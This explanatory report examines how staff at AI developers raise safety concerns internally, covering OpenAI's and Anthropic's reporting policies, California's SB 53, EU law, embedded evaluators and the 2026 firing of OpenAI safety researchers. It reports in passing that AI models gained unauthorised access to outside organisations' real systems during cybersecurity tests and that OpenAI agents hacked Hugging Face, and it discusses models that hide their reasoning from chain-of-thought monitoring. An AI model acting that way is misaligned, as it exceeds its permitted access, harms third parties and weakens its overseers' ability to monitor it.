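# Internal safety reporting by staff at AI developers and the effect of visible leadership attention

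## What an internal safety report is and why AI developers depend on it

An internal safety report is a concern about an AI system's safety, or about the developer's conduct, that an employee raises with someone inside the company who could act on it. It may be an informal remark or a written complaint to a named officer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still do much of their safety testing in-house. An employee is therefore usually the first person able to see that something has gone wrong. Whether anyone with authority hears of it depends on whether that employee reports it and whether whoever receives the report passes it on.

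### From noticing to feedback

In a hypothetical case, a developer is a week away from releasing a new model. It has run its safety evaluations, which typically involve giving the model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The model passed an evaluation that measures how much it would help someone break into a computer network. While reading the test logs for an unrelated reason, an engineer notices that the version number doesn't match the release. Someone ran the test on a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that is three weeks older than the model about to ship. The newer version might also pass, but nobody knows yet.

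The engineer noticed by luck, and real faults in test set-ups have gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic discovered this by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the search missed and staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All four incidents resulted from a misconfiguration that connected supposedly sealed tests to the open internet. Evidence of the January incident had been in the company's files for about seven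 months, but staff could not report it until someone noticed it. Noticing also depends on record-keeping. The engineer could make her comparison only because the log included a version number. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a trade-press commentary, recommends that every evaluation leave a record like those kept for software deployments, which list the version, the configuration and the person who approved it.

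Next she has to judge that the mismatch matters. Three weeks of further training may have changed little. The evaluations team may have rerun the test and filed the result somewhere else. Cybersecurity is not her field. Any of these reasonable thoughts can keep her from raising the problem, even if nobody has decided to hide anything. She also has only a week. By comparison, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at well-known whistleblower cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020, and found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

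Then she must choose whom to tell. Her manager is the obvious choice, but may also be responsible for meeting the release date. The evaluations team could probably settle the question in ten minutes, but would have to admit a mistake. If she mentions it to a colleague over lunch, the colleague may agree that it is odd, but each may assume the other will follow up.

Suppose she files a ticket instead. Somebody then has to triage it, which means judging how urgent it is and passing it to the right person. Because the ticket is titled "version mismatch in eval log", it looks like a clerical error and joins a queue that the team reviews every other Thursday. By the time they review it, the model has been released. Such mistakes are more likely when there are many reports. Beri and Baker cite a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, left 30 to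 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. A developer's own channel presumably handles far fewer, but here misfiling one ticket is enough to delay the review of her concern until after the release.

If the ticket gets through, the person who can postpone the release still has to hear about it in a way that makes the problem clear. People tend to shorten messages when they pass them upwards. "We tested the wrong model" becomes "a documentation issue with one of the evals", and the executive signs off on Friday, unaware that the issue she heard about was important.

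The process can work even if the executive doesn't do what the engineer wants. She could hold the release until the test is rerun, or have it rerun while the launch goes ahead. She could also decide that a second evaluation, on the right version, already covers the same risk, and she may well be right. The process fails when nobody makes a decision, or when someone promises a rerun and then puts it off because of the launch.

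The last step is feedback, when someone tells the engineer what the company decided and why. This takes a few minutes and is easy to forget. Without it, she can't tell whether the test was rerun and passed or nobody read her ticket, and she will remember that the next time she finds something. Beri and Baker looked for signs that whistleblowers had doubted whether anyone would act on their information, and found such doubt in 12 of the 17 cases where they could tell. All of those people eventually reported, so the figure doesn't measure how many others stayed quiet because of the same doubt.

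### Four ways of raising a concern

The engineer's choice of whom to tell also determines who will know that she spoke and what record will remain. A remark to a manager is quick and private, but it leaves no record, so the manager can forget it, and a year later the two can disagree in good faith about what she said. A post on an internal forum, such as a company-wide chat channel, reaches many colleagues, perhaps including someone who knows the answer. It shows her name and the date, and everyone can see how the company responds.

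A formal channel is a designated route for reports, such as a hotline or a named officer, with rules on handling and confidentiality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft, whose employees can use its existing concern-reporting channels to raise problems with its AI safety framework, with the option of anonymity and with protection from retaliation (harm done to someone for reporting). A formal channel creates a record of each report and makes a particular person responsible for dealing with it. Using one also feels like a serious step, so an engineer who finds a mismatched version number may think the problem too small to report that way.

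External whistleblowing means taking a concern to a regulator, a journalist or the public, so it falls outside the definition of an internal report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that people usually raise a concern informally first, generally more than once. Almost all of them then try an official channel, and they approach the press only when that has failed. Beri and Baker's cases only partly fit this pattern. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, while at least 83% of the final reports went outside. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the interviews and press coverage they relied on seldom record informal conversations with a manager. Transformer's account and Beri and Baker's cases also over-represent failures, because employees whose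 managers fixed the problem had no reason to call a journalist. Neither source can therefore show how often the private routes work.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Regulators, auditors and journalists mostly cannot find the mismatched version for themselves, so it matters more whether the engineer speaks up.

Test results are one reason AI developers depend on internal safety reports. If a company's passing result came from a different version of the model than the one it released, the public would see only the claim that the model had passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information. Professional evaluators from outside the company would be slightly better placed. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful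 external testing* (2026), outside tests until recently often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Evaluators would then have the right version and might discover its dangers on their own, but they would not know that the company's own pass belonged to a different version. They would also arrive too late for anything that went wrong during development.

Much of what could go wrong happens before release, because developers use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that after a public release, users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use produces none of these signals. Regulators cannot reliably determine which systems a company is running internally, what those systems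 can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety procedures. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since regulators need this information to oversee companies but could compel its disclosure only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where the regulator has inspectors on site. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell, and acknowledges that its own account is speculative because outsiders have so little information.

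Near misses, failures that could have caused harm but didn't, are even harder to see. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems. If the engineer's report works as it should, the result is a near miss that only her colleagues can learn from. Even a real intrusion can go unnoticed. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that two of the organisations Claude models broke into told Anthropic they had not detected the intrusion.

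A serious objection to all this is that companies have begun to let outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities that insiders had presumably missed.

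Embedded evaluators still depend on employees to tell them where to look. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend), except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that negotiators had also discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for employees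 to speak to them privately. An embedded evaluator gives an engineer one more person to tell about a concern, but she still has to decide to report it.

### Three questions and the tools for answering them

Of the many things that might influence her decision and its reception, three deserve particular attention because leaders can change them fairly cheaply.

Leader deniability is a leader's ability to claim credibly not to have known of a problem. An executive who can say afterwards that nobody told her has less reason to want to see an engineer's safety report. Do staff file fewer reports under such leaders?

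Another factor is visibility. Leaders can show staff that they look for safety problems and respond to them. Colleagues may also be able to see who speaks up, which could encourage an engineer who wants to be thought conscientious or deter one who is afraid of looking foolish. Evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger.

The engineer probably agrees that staff should report faulty tests. The remaining question is whether a reminder that morning would have made her more likely to do it. This is a question about norm salience, which is how strongly a shared rule of conduct is in a person's mind when they decide.

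No published experiment seems to have tested any of this inside an AI developer. The evidence comes mostly from behavioural economics and from hospitals, factories and other firms. How useful it is for AI companies depends partly on how the researchers obtained it.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers bring volunteers into a controlled setting, usually pay them according to their choices, and change one feature of the situation for a randomly selected group. If that group behaves differently by more than chance would explain, the changed feature is the likely cause. The weakness is that the stakes are small and the participants are often strangers. A randomised field experiment applies the same method to a real workplace. For instance, managers might make monthly safety visits to a randomly chosen half of a hospital's wards and change nothing for the other half. In a vignette study, participants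 read a short invented story, much like the engineer's, and say what they would do in her place. Researchers can easily vary details such as whether the manager is friendly or the release is near, but they measure only intentions, and people who say they would report their boss may not do it.

Results often come in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 10% of staff report a fault without a reminder and 15% do so with one, the reminder has added five percentage points. The same result is a 50% increase, which sounds much larger.

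Several of the laboratory studies build on the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much of it to give to a second person, who must accept the result. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything, yet many people give some away. Experimenters can change what the dictator knows about the consequences for the other person, or who is watching, and see whether people still give. The game can show how people use excuses and react to an audience, but not how much either would affect an engineer whose job is at stake, because the players have no manager or release date.

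## The reporting channels at AI developers and what reaches their leaders

What happens if the engineer with the mismatched version number uses a formal channel depends on her employer. Only a few companies have published their rules. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, before any other developer of leading AI models (OpenAI, 2024), and replaced it with a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy for one kind of report in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies as of late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff who want to raise concerns.

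An unpublished policy may still be a good one. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so staff at the companies that haven't published their policies presumably have a way to report concerns. But people outside those companies, including anyone considering a job there, can't tell what would happen to a report.

### OpenAI's two categories of concern

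OpenAI's 2024 policy was three pages long and applied to officers, employees and "extended workers" such as contractors. They could report to a manager, HR, anyone in the legal team, or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI had opened in April 2024. The policy listed AI safety as a suitable subject, but only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. Concerns about business decisions, including product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject.

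This would have been a problem for the engineer. She thinks a launch is about to go ahead based on the wrong test, but she doesn't know that anyone broke a rule. Under the 2024 policy, Legal could reasonably have sent her concern back to the people running the launch. OpenAI also asked staff not to carry out their own review or investigation, which would be awkward for her if she wanted to find out whether a colleague had already rerun the test before reporting her concern. If she gave her name, she might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis".

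In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) extended the policy to interns and anyone else providing services to the company. The revised policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law, regulation or company policy, although a breach of OpenAI's own AI policies counts only if intentional. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in launch processes and failures to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The mismatched version number easily qualifies as an AI Safety Concern, so the engineer can report it without accusing anyone.

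OpenAI would prefer that she first raise her concern in ordinary conversation, because judging it takes a lot of context. She can also go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then consults people who know the subject and tries to find out whether the right decision makers have enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

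When an employee reports a version mismatch, it makes sense for Compliance to check that the right people made the decision with the right information. The executive approving the release needs to know which model her staff tested, and Compliance can make sure that she does. The process is much weaker for an employee who believes that well-informed leaders have made a dangerous choice, because Compliance can complete the same check and close the matter without anyone reconsidering the decision.

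OpenAI's deadlines also depend on the category. For misconduct reports, the company aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing some cases, such as those involving retaliation or harassment. For AI Safety Concerns, it promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review is over. The engineer would therefore get a timetable for a complaint that a colleague had deliberately hidden the mismatch, but not for her concern about the untested model. Even the 30-day update would probably come too late for a release a week away.

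The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone, but it does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. A manager who marks the engineer down for poor judgement a month after her report will probably call it performance management, and the policy contains no test for deciding whether it is retaliation.

An OpenAI employee can contact a government agency without notifying the company first. OpenAI mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as one option, including for potentially catastrophic safety issues. Employees have less freedom to speak to journalists. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy revision, it noted that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

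### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's published reporting channel is for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic has not released the internal policies that cover other kinds of misconduct. The published policy is written mainly for employees and board members, though AIWI read it as also open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service.

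When Anthropic first published the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and complaints about the officer went to the company's president. This improved on the general commitment in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which provided for anonymous reports to the officer. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the scaling policy and approves decisions to develop or release models, so an engineer who thinks a release breaks the rules may be reporting it to the person who approved it.

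Anthropic has since addressed part of this. It updated its reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives staff a choice of recipients, which must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. In it, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct problems it can substantiate, document its findings and protect reporters from retaliation, but it does not promise to tell reporters what it found. Some wording may have changed again, since *Provision record* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a newer version of the document captured on 21 October.

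The option to ask informally could be important. An engineer who notices something odd about a test but does not know whether it amounts to "noncompliance" may be willing to send a question when she would not file a report.

The channel's coverage depends on what the Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to do, so an employee can't report the company for breaking a commitment it has dropped. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Missing one of those goals is therefore not necessarily a breach, although Anthropic has to discuss the miss in its next Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,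 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that the rewrite abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

The engineer's case would be fairly strong if a Risk Report cited the old test as evidence about the new model, because Anthropic commits to documenting relevant evaluations for each model the report covers. If the result appeared only in an internal launch document, she would find it harder to show that anyone had breached the policy. She could still raise it with her manager or use one of the unpublished policies.

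Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's use of such agreements drew wide criticism before it published its own policy in 2024.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code. As enacted, these sections protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

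The Act protects such an employee from retaliation if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act, for example by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report her concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

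Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously, and send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Employees need only a good-faith belief to report through this process. Every covered developer, regardless of revenue, must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can do this by keeping a notice on display in the workplace, or by sending a written notice every year and having staff acknowledge it.

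The engineer, who found the mismatch by chance and outside her own field, probably would not count as a covered employee. SB 53 may not help her if her job does not involve managing the risk of critical incidents, even though an evaluations specialist would have wanted to know what she found. An older provision, section 1102.5, protects California employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, but an honest testing mistake may not be one. AIWI observes that OpenAI's policy does not limit the anonymous channel to employees who manage these risks, and commends the company for apparently treating all its employees as covered.

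Employees can enforce a statute, but AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate usually creates no legal right of its own, because American technology companies typically hire people on terms that let either side end the employment at will. Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. If she wins, the court can also award her legal fees.

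AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy omits several of the Act's requirements, including the monthly updates and the regular notice to employees. OpenAI must follow the Act regardless of what its policy says, and AIWI accepts that the company may already comply in practice. But an engineer who read only the policy would not know that she might be entitled to monthly updates.

### What executives and directors must hear

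All these channels bring a report to someone in the company. They differ a good deal in whether it has to go any further.

| Channel | Leaders who hear of a report | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | The board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegation is | No fixed interval |
| OpenAI, AI Safety Concerns | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" | No fixed interval |
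| Anthropic, breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The board | Quarterly for all reports; promptly if Anthropic substantiates one that involves a material safety risk |
| SB 53's anonymous process | Officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing | At least quarterly |

At OpenAI, Compliance and the experts it consults decide how far up the company a safety concern goes. Filtering is useful because directors who received every disagreement about a model's behaviour would soon stop reading them, and most such disagreements are best settled by people who know the system. But the board may never learn about a concern that Compliance wrongly considered minor or already settled. If the engineer's report again arrived under the title "version mismatch in eval log", OpenAI's policy would not require anyone to show it to a director.

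Anthropic leaves less to discretion, since its board must receive quarterly updates about reports of potential breaches even when the company has found nothing wrong. Those updates could be detailed or just a few numbers on a slide. SB 53 is stricter because it requires companies to share the disclosures and responses themselves. Neither arrangement would help much with a problem that comes up a week before a release, because the model could have been public for two months by the next quarterly update. Anthropic must promptly notify the board only once it has substantiated the report and judged the risk material.

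A quarterly packet also makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody told her about a problem, though she may keep some deniability if she doesn't read it. What she knew can matter legally, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who had never heard of the version mismatch could rely on that exemption more easily than one who had received the engineer's report.

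The rules for accusations against leaders have more gaps. Under SB 53, a report doesn't have to go to an officer or director it accuses, but it must go to the other officers, who may be the accused person's close colleagues. Anthropic's policy requires a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to at least one board member, but that member doesn't have to be independent of management and could be an executive. OpenAI confirms there are no conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case, but AIWI found no separate path in OpenAI's policy for complaints about senior leaders.

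Staff criticism can also reach Anthropic's directors without anyone alleging a breach. Before finishing a Risk Report, the company asks staff for feedback on gaps and weak reasoning. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After approving the report, they must share both documents with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic had committed to sharing the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely as the company grew.

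This might be the easiest route for the engineer, because a comment that a test on page 40 used an old checkpoint is ordinary technical review. It would work only if the test appeared in a Risk Report and the timing suited her, since these reports come out a few times a year.

### Protection outside California

OpenAI's policy gives an employee in Dublin rights that a colleague in San Francisco may lack. The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. To comply, OpenAI extends protection in the EU to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and people who help someone report. It also promises not to reveal who made a report to anyone beyond authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it.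 AIWI notes that this consent rule appears only in the policy's EU appendix.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. The directive should therefore protect an employee in the EU who reports that her company has broken its duties under the Act. Public disclosure is riskier. According to OpenAI's appendix, EU law may in limited circumstances protect someone who goes to the press, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in the time allowed, or when she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

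The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help fill the gap, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the position in January 2026. Existing federal law can put people who report internally at a disadvantage. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law, do not protect employees who report inside their company but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

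Partly for this reason, some whistleblower lawyers advise people to be very careful with internal channels. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Commission involved people who had first reported internally. It also reports that 75% of the successful whistleblowers at the Commission in 2021 had started internally. If most people report internally first, they will face most of the retaliation even if internal reporting is no more dangerous than going outside. The gap between the two figures might reflect a real difference in risk, or it might arise because employers can only punish people they know have reported, or because the figures describe different groups.

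AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. This is reasonable advice for someone about to accuse an executive of hiding a catastrophic risk, but it is a lot to ask of an engineer who has found an odd version number. The model may also be released before she can see a lawyer.

Congress could also override, or pre-empt, state protections by passing a federal AI law. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft would leave states free to legislate on whistleblowing. Mowshowitz objected that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had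 set as its condition for overriding state law.

Cimino's assurance may not fully protect SB 53's whistleblower rules. He also argued for common federal standards on public disclosure of testing and on incident reporting, both of which SB 53 regulates. One of the two grounds for a protected report in California is that the developer has broken SB 53. If a federal law displaced the state's disclosure duties, the whistleblower sections could remain unchanged but cover fewer violations.

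### What outside assessments measure

AIWI has made the most detailed public assessment of these policies. It assessed OpenAI's 2024 version against the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. It also compared the policy's claims with data on internal practices from the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. Whistleblowing scholars and lawyers contributed, including the convenor of the international standard on internal reporting systems. AIWI then sent OpenAI 13 recommendations.

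After the 2026 revision, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun its revision before the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear from the count how much influence they had. The count also combines recommendations that were significantly met with those that were partly met. AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements, the larger role for Compliance and the separate category for AI safety, as partial answers to its concerns. The third is the new set of deadlines, which apply to misconduct reports rather than AI Safety Concerns. The revision therefore helps an engineer with a concern about a model less than the count suggests.

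AIWI still found gaps in the policy. It doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and senior executives. It gives employees no way to appeal Compliance's conclusions and no direct route to the board's safety committee. It also doesn't rule out OpenAI using attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report confidential, which could hurt an employee who reports a concern and later sues for retaliation. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and planned a fuller one.

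Two other assessments are narrower. The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator for whistleblowing policies, and the 2025 academic review of frontier safety frameworks that described Microsoft's reporting channels also rates how far such frameworks provide for a speak-up culture. All three assessments rely mainly on documents, so a company can score well with a carefully written policy that nobody uses, while another might score badly even though its researchers routinely argue about test results in the corridor. AIWI goes too far when it suggests that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. An unpublished policy is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence about how a company treats people who report.

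AIWI acknowledges the limitation and distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing what happens under it. Companies could release the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. The engineer would learn much more from regular figures like these than from a longer policy. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally, and AIWI considers it the first leading AI developer to make that commitment publicly. Anthropic had earlier shared some information about the channel's use, but only informally, in a review with METR.

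### Embedded evaluators as another route

Staff may also be able to take a concern to an embedded evaluator, such as a member of the METR team at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among five principles for federal legislation. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, advocates similar steps. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, evaluators under Amodei's proposal would assess whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate.

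An evaluator with that job would have good reason to care about a test on the wrong checkpoint, and she would understand the problem without much explanation, which the staff of a regulator's hotline might not. If AIWI has read Anthropic's reporting policy correctly, an evaluator could submit a report through the company's own channel without naming the engineer, though the company might still guess who had talked to her.

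It is less clear that the law would protect the engineer. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A METR evaluator is not a public authority, a fellow employee or someone with authority over the engineer, so the statute does not clearly cover a conversation with her. OpenAI's policy has a similar gap, because the "outside authorities" to which staff can always report are government bodies. Anthropic lets its staff share most information with the METR team, but this permission protects them less than a right to sue over retaliation would. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, it could close the gap by protecting employees who report to them.

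## What AI staff have done with their concerns

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked with outside safety organisations, a kind of contact that California's whistleblower law doesn't clearly protect. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak believe the company wanted them gone because they had put safety first.

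OpenAI has confirmed little beyond the dismissals and the investigation that led to them, although this is one of the best-documented cases at an AI developer. Most other details come from the researchers, who have a stake in the story, or from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The evidence on earlier cases comes from a similar mix of sources.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. Balesni was concerned about the chain of thought, the running notes a reasoning model writes while working on a problem, which staff can read to catch the model misbehaving. In summer 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit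 Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

So far the process had mostly worked. OpenAI's policy asks staff to raise concerns in ordinary conversation first, and Balesni's concern reached the company's top leaders before the end of summer. After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the researchers on the need for an industry-wide commitment to keep models monitorable. It isn't clear what, if anything, the company decided about the proposal.

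After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR and Redwood got six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR, which hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

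On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

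Each of the three fired researchers says OpenAI gave a different reason. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it thinks she did wrong. If her account is right, reporting a mistake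 contributed to her firing. That would give an evaluations team that had just discovered it had tested the wrong model a reason not to report it.

OpenAI's fullest answer is a statement from its research leaders, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, that the firings were not about safety concerns, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They didn't say what the further breach was.

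In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode urging staff to object loudly, Wiblin argues that the stated reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak, differed from person to person and were given in simultaneous meetings. The simultaneous meetings are weak evidence of a pretext, since an employer that reaches three decisions in one investigation has good reason to announce them together. The unexplained breach weakens OpenAI's account more, because nobody outside the company can check it, but OpenAI may be keeping quiet to protect the secret it thinks someone leaked. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

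The researchers probably wouldn't have legal protection even if their account is correct. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and doubts that there should be one. Representative Greg Casar nonetheless said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the letter said the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. OpenAI's research leaders say that staff have spirited and highly critical debates every day. Both accounts could be true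 if staff still argue freely about research but avoid anything that might involve an outsider.

### Aschenbrenner, Leike and Gebru

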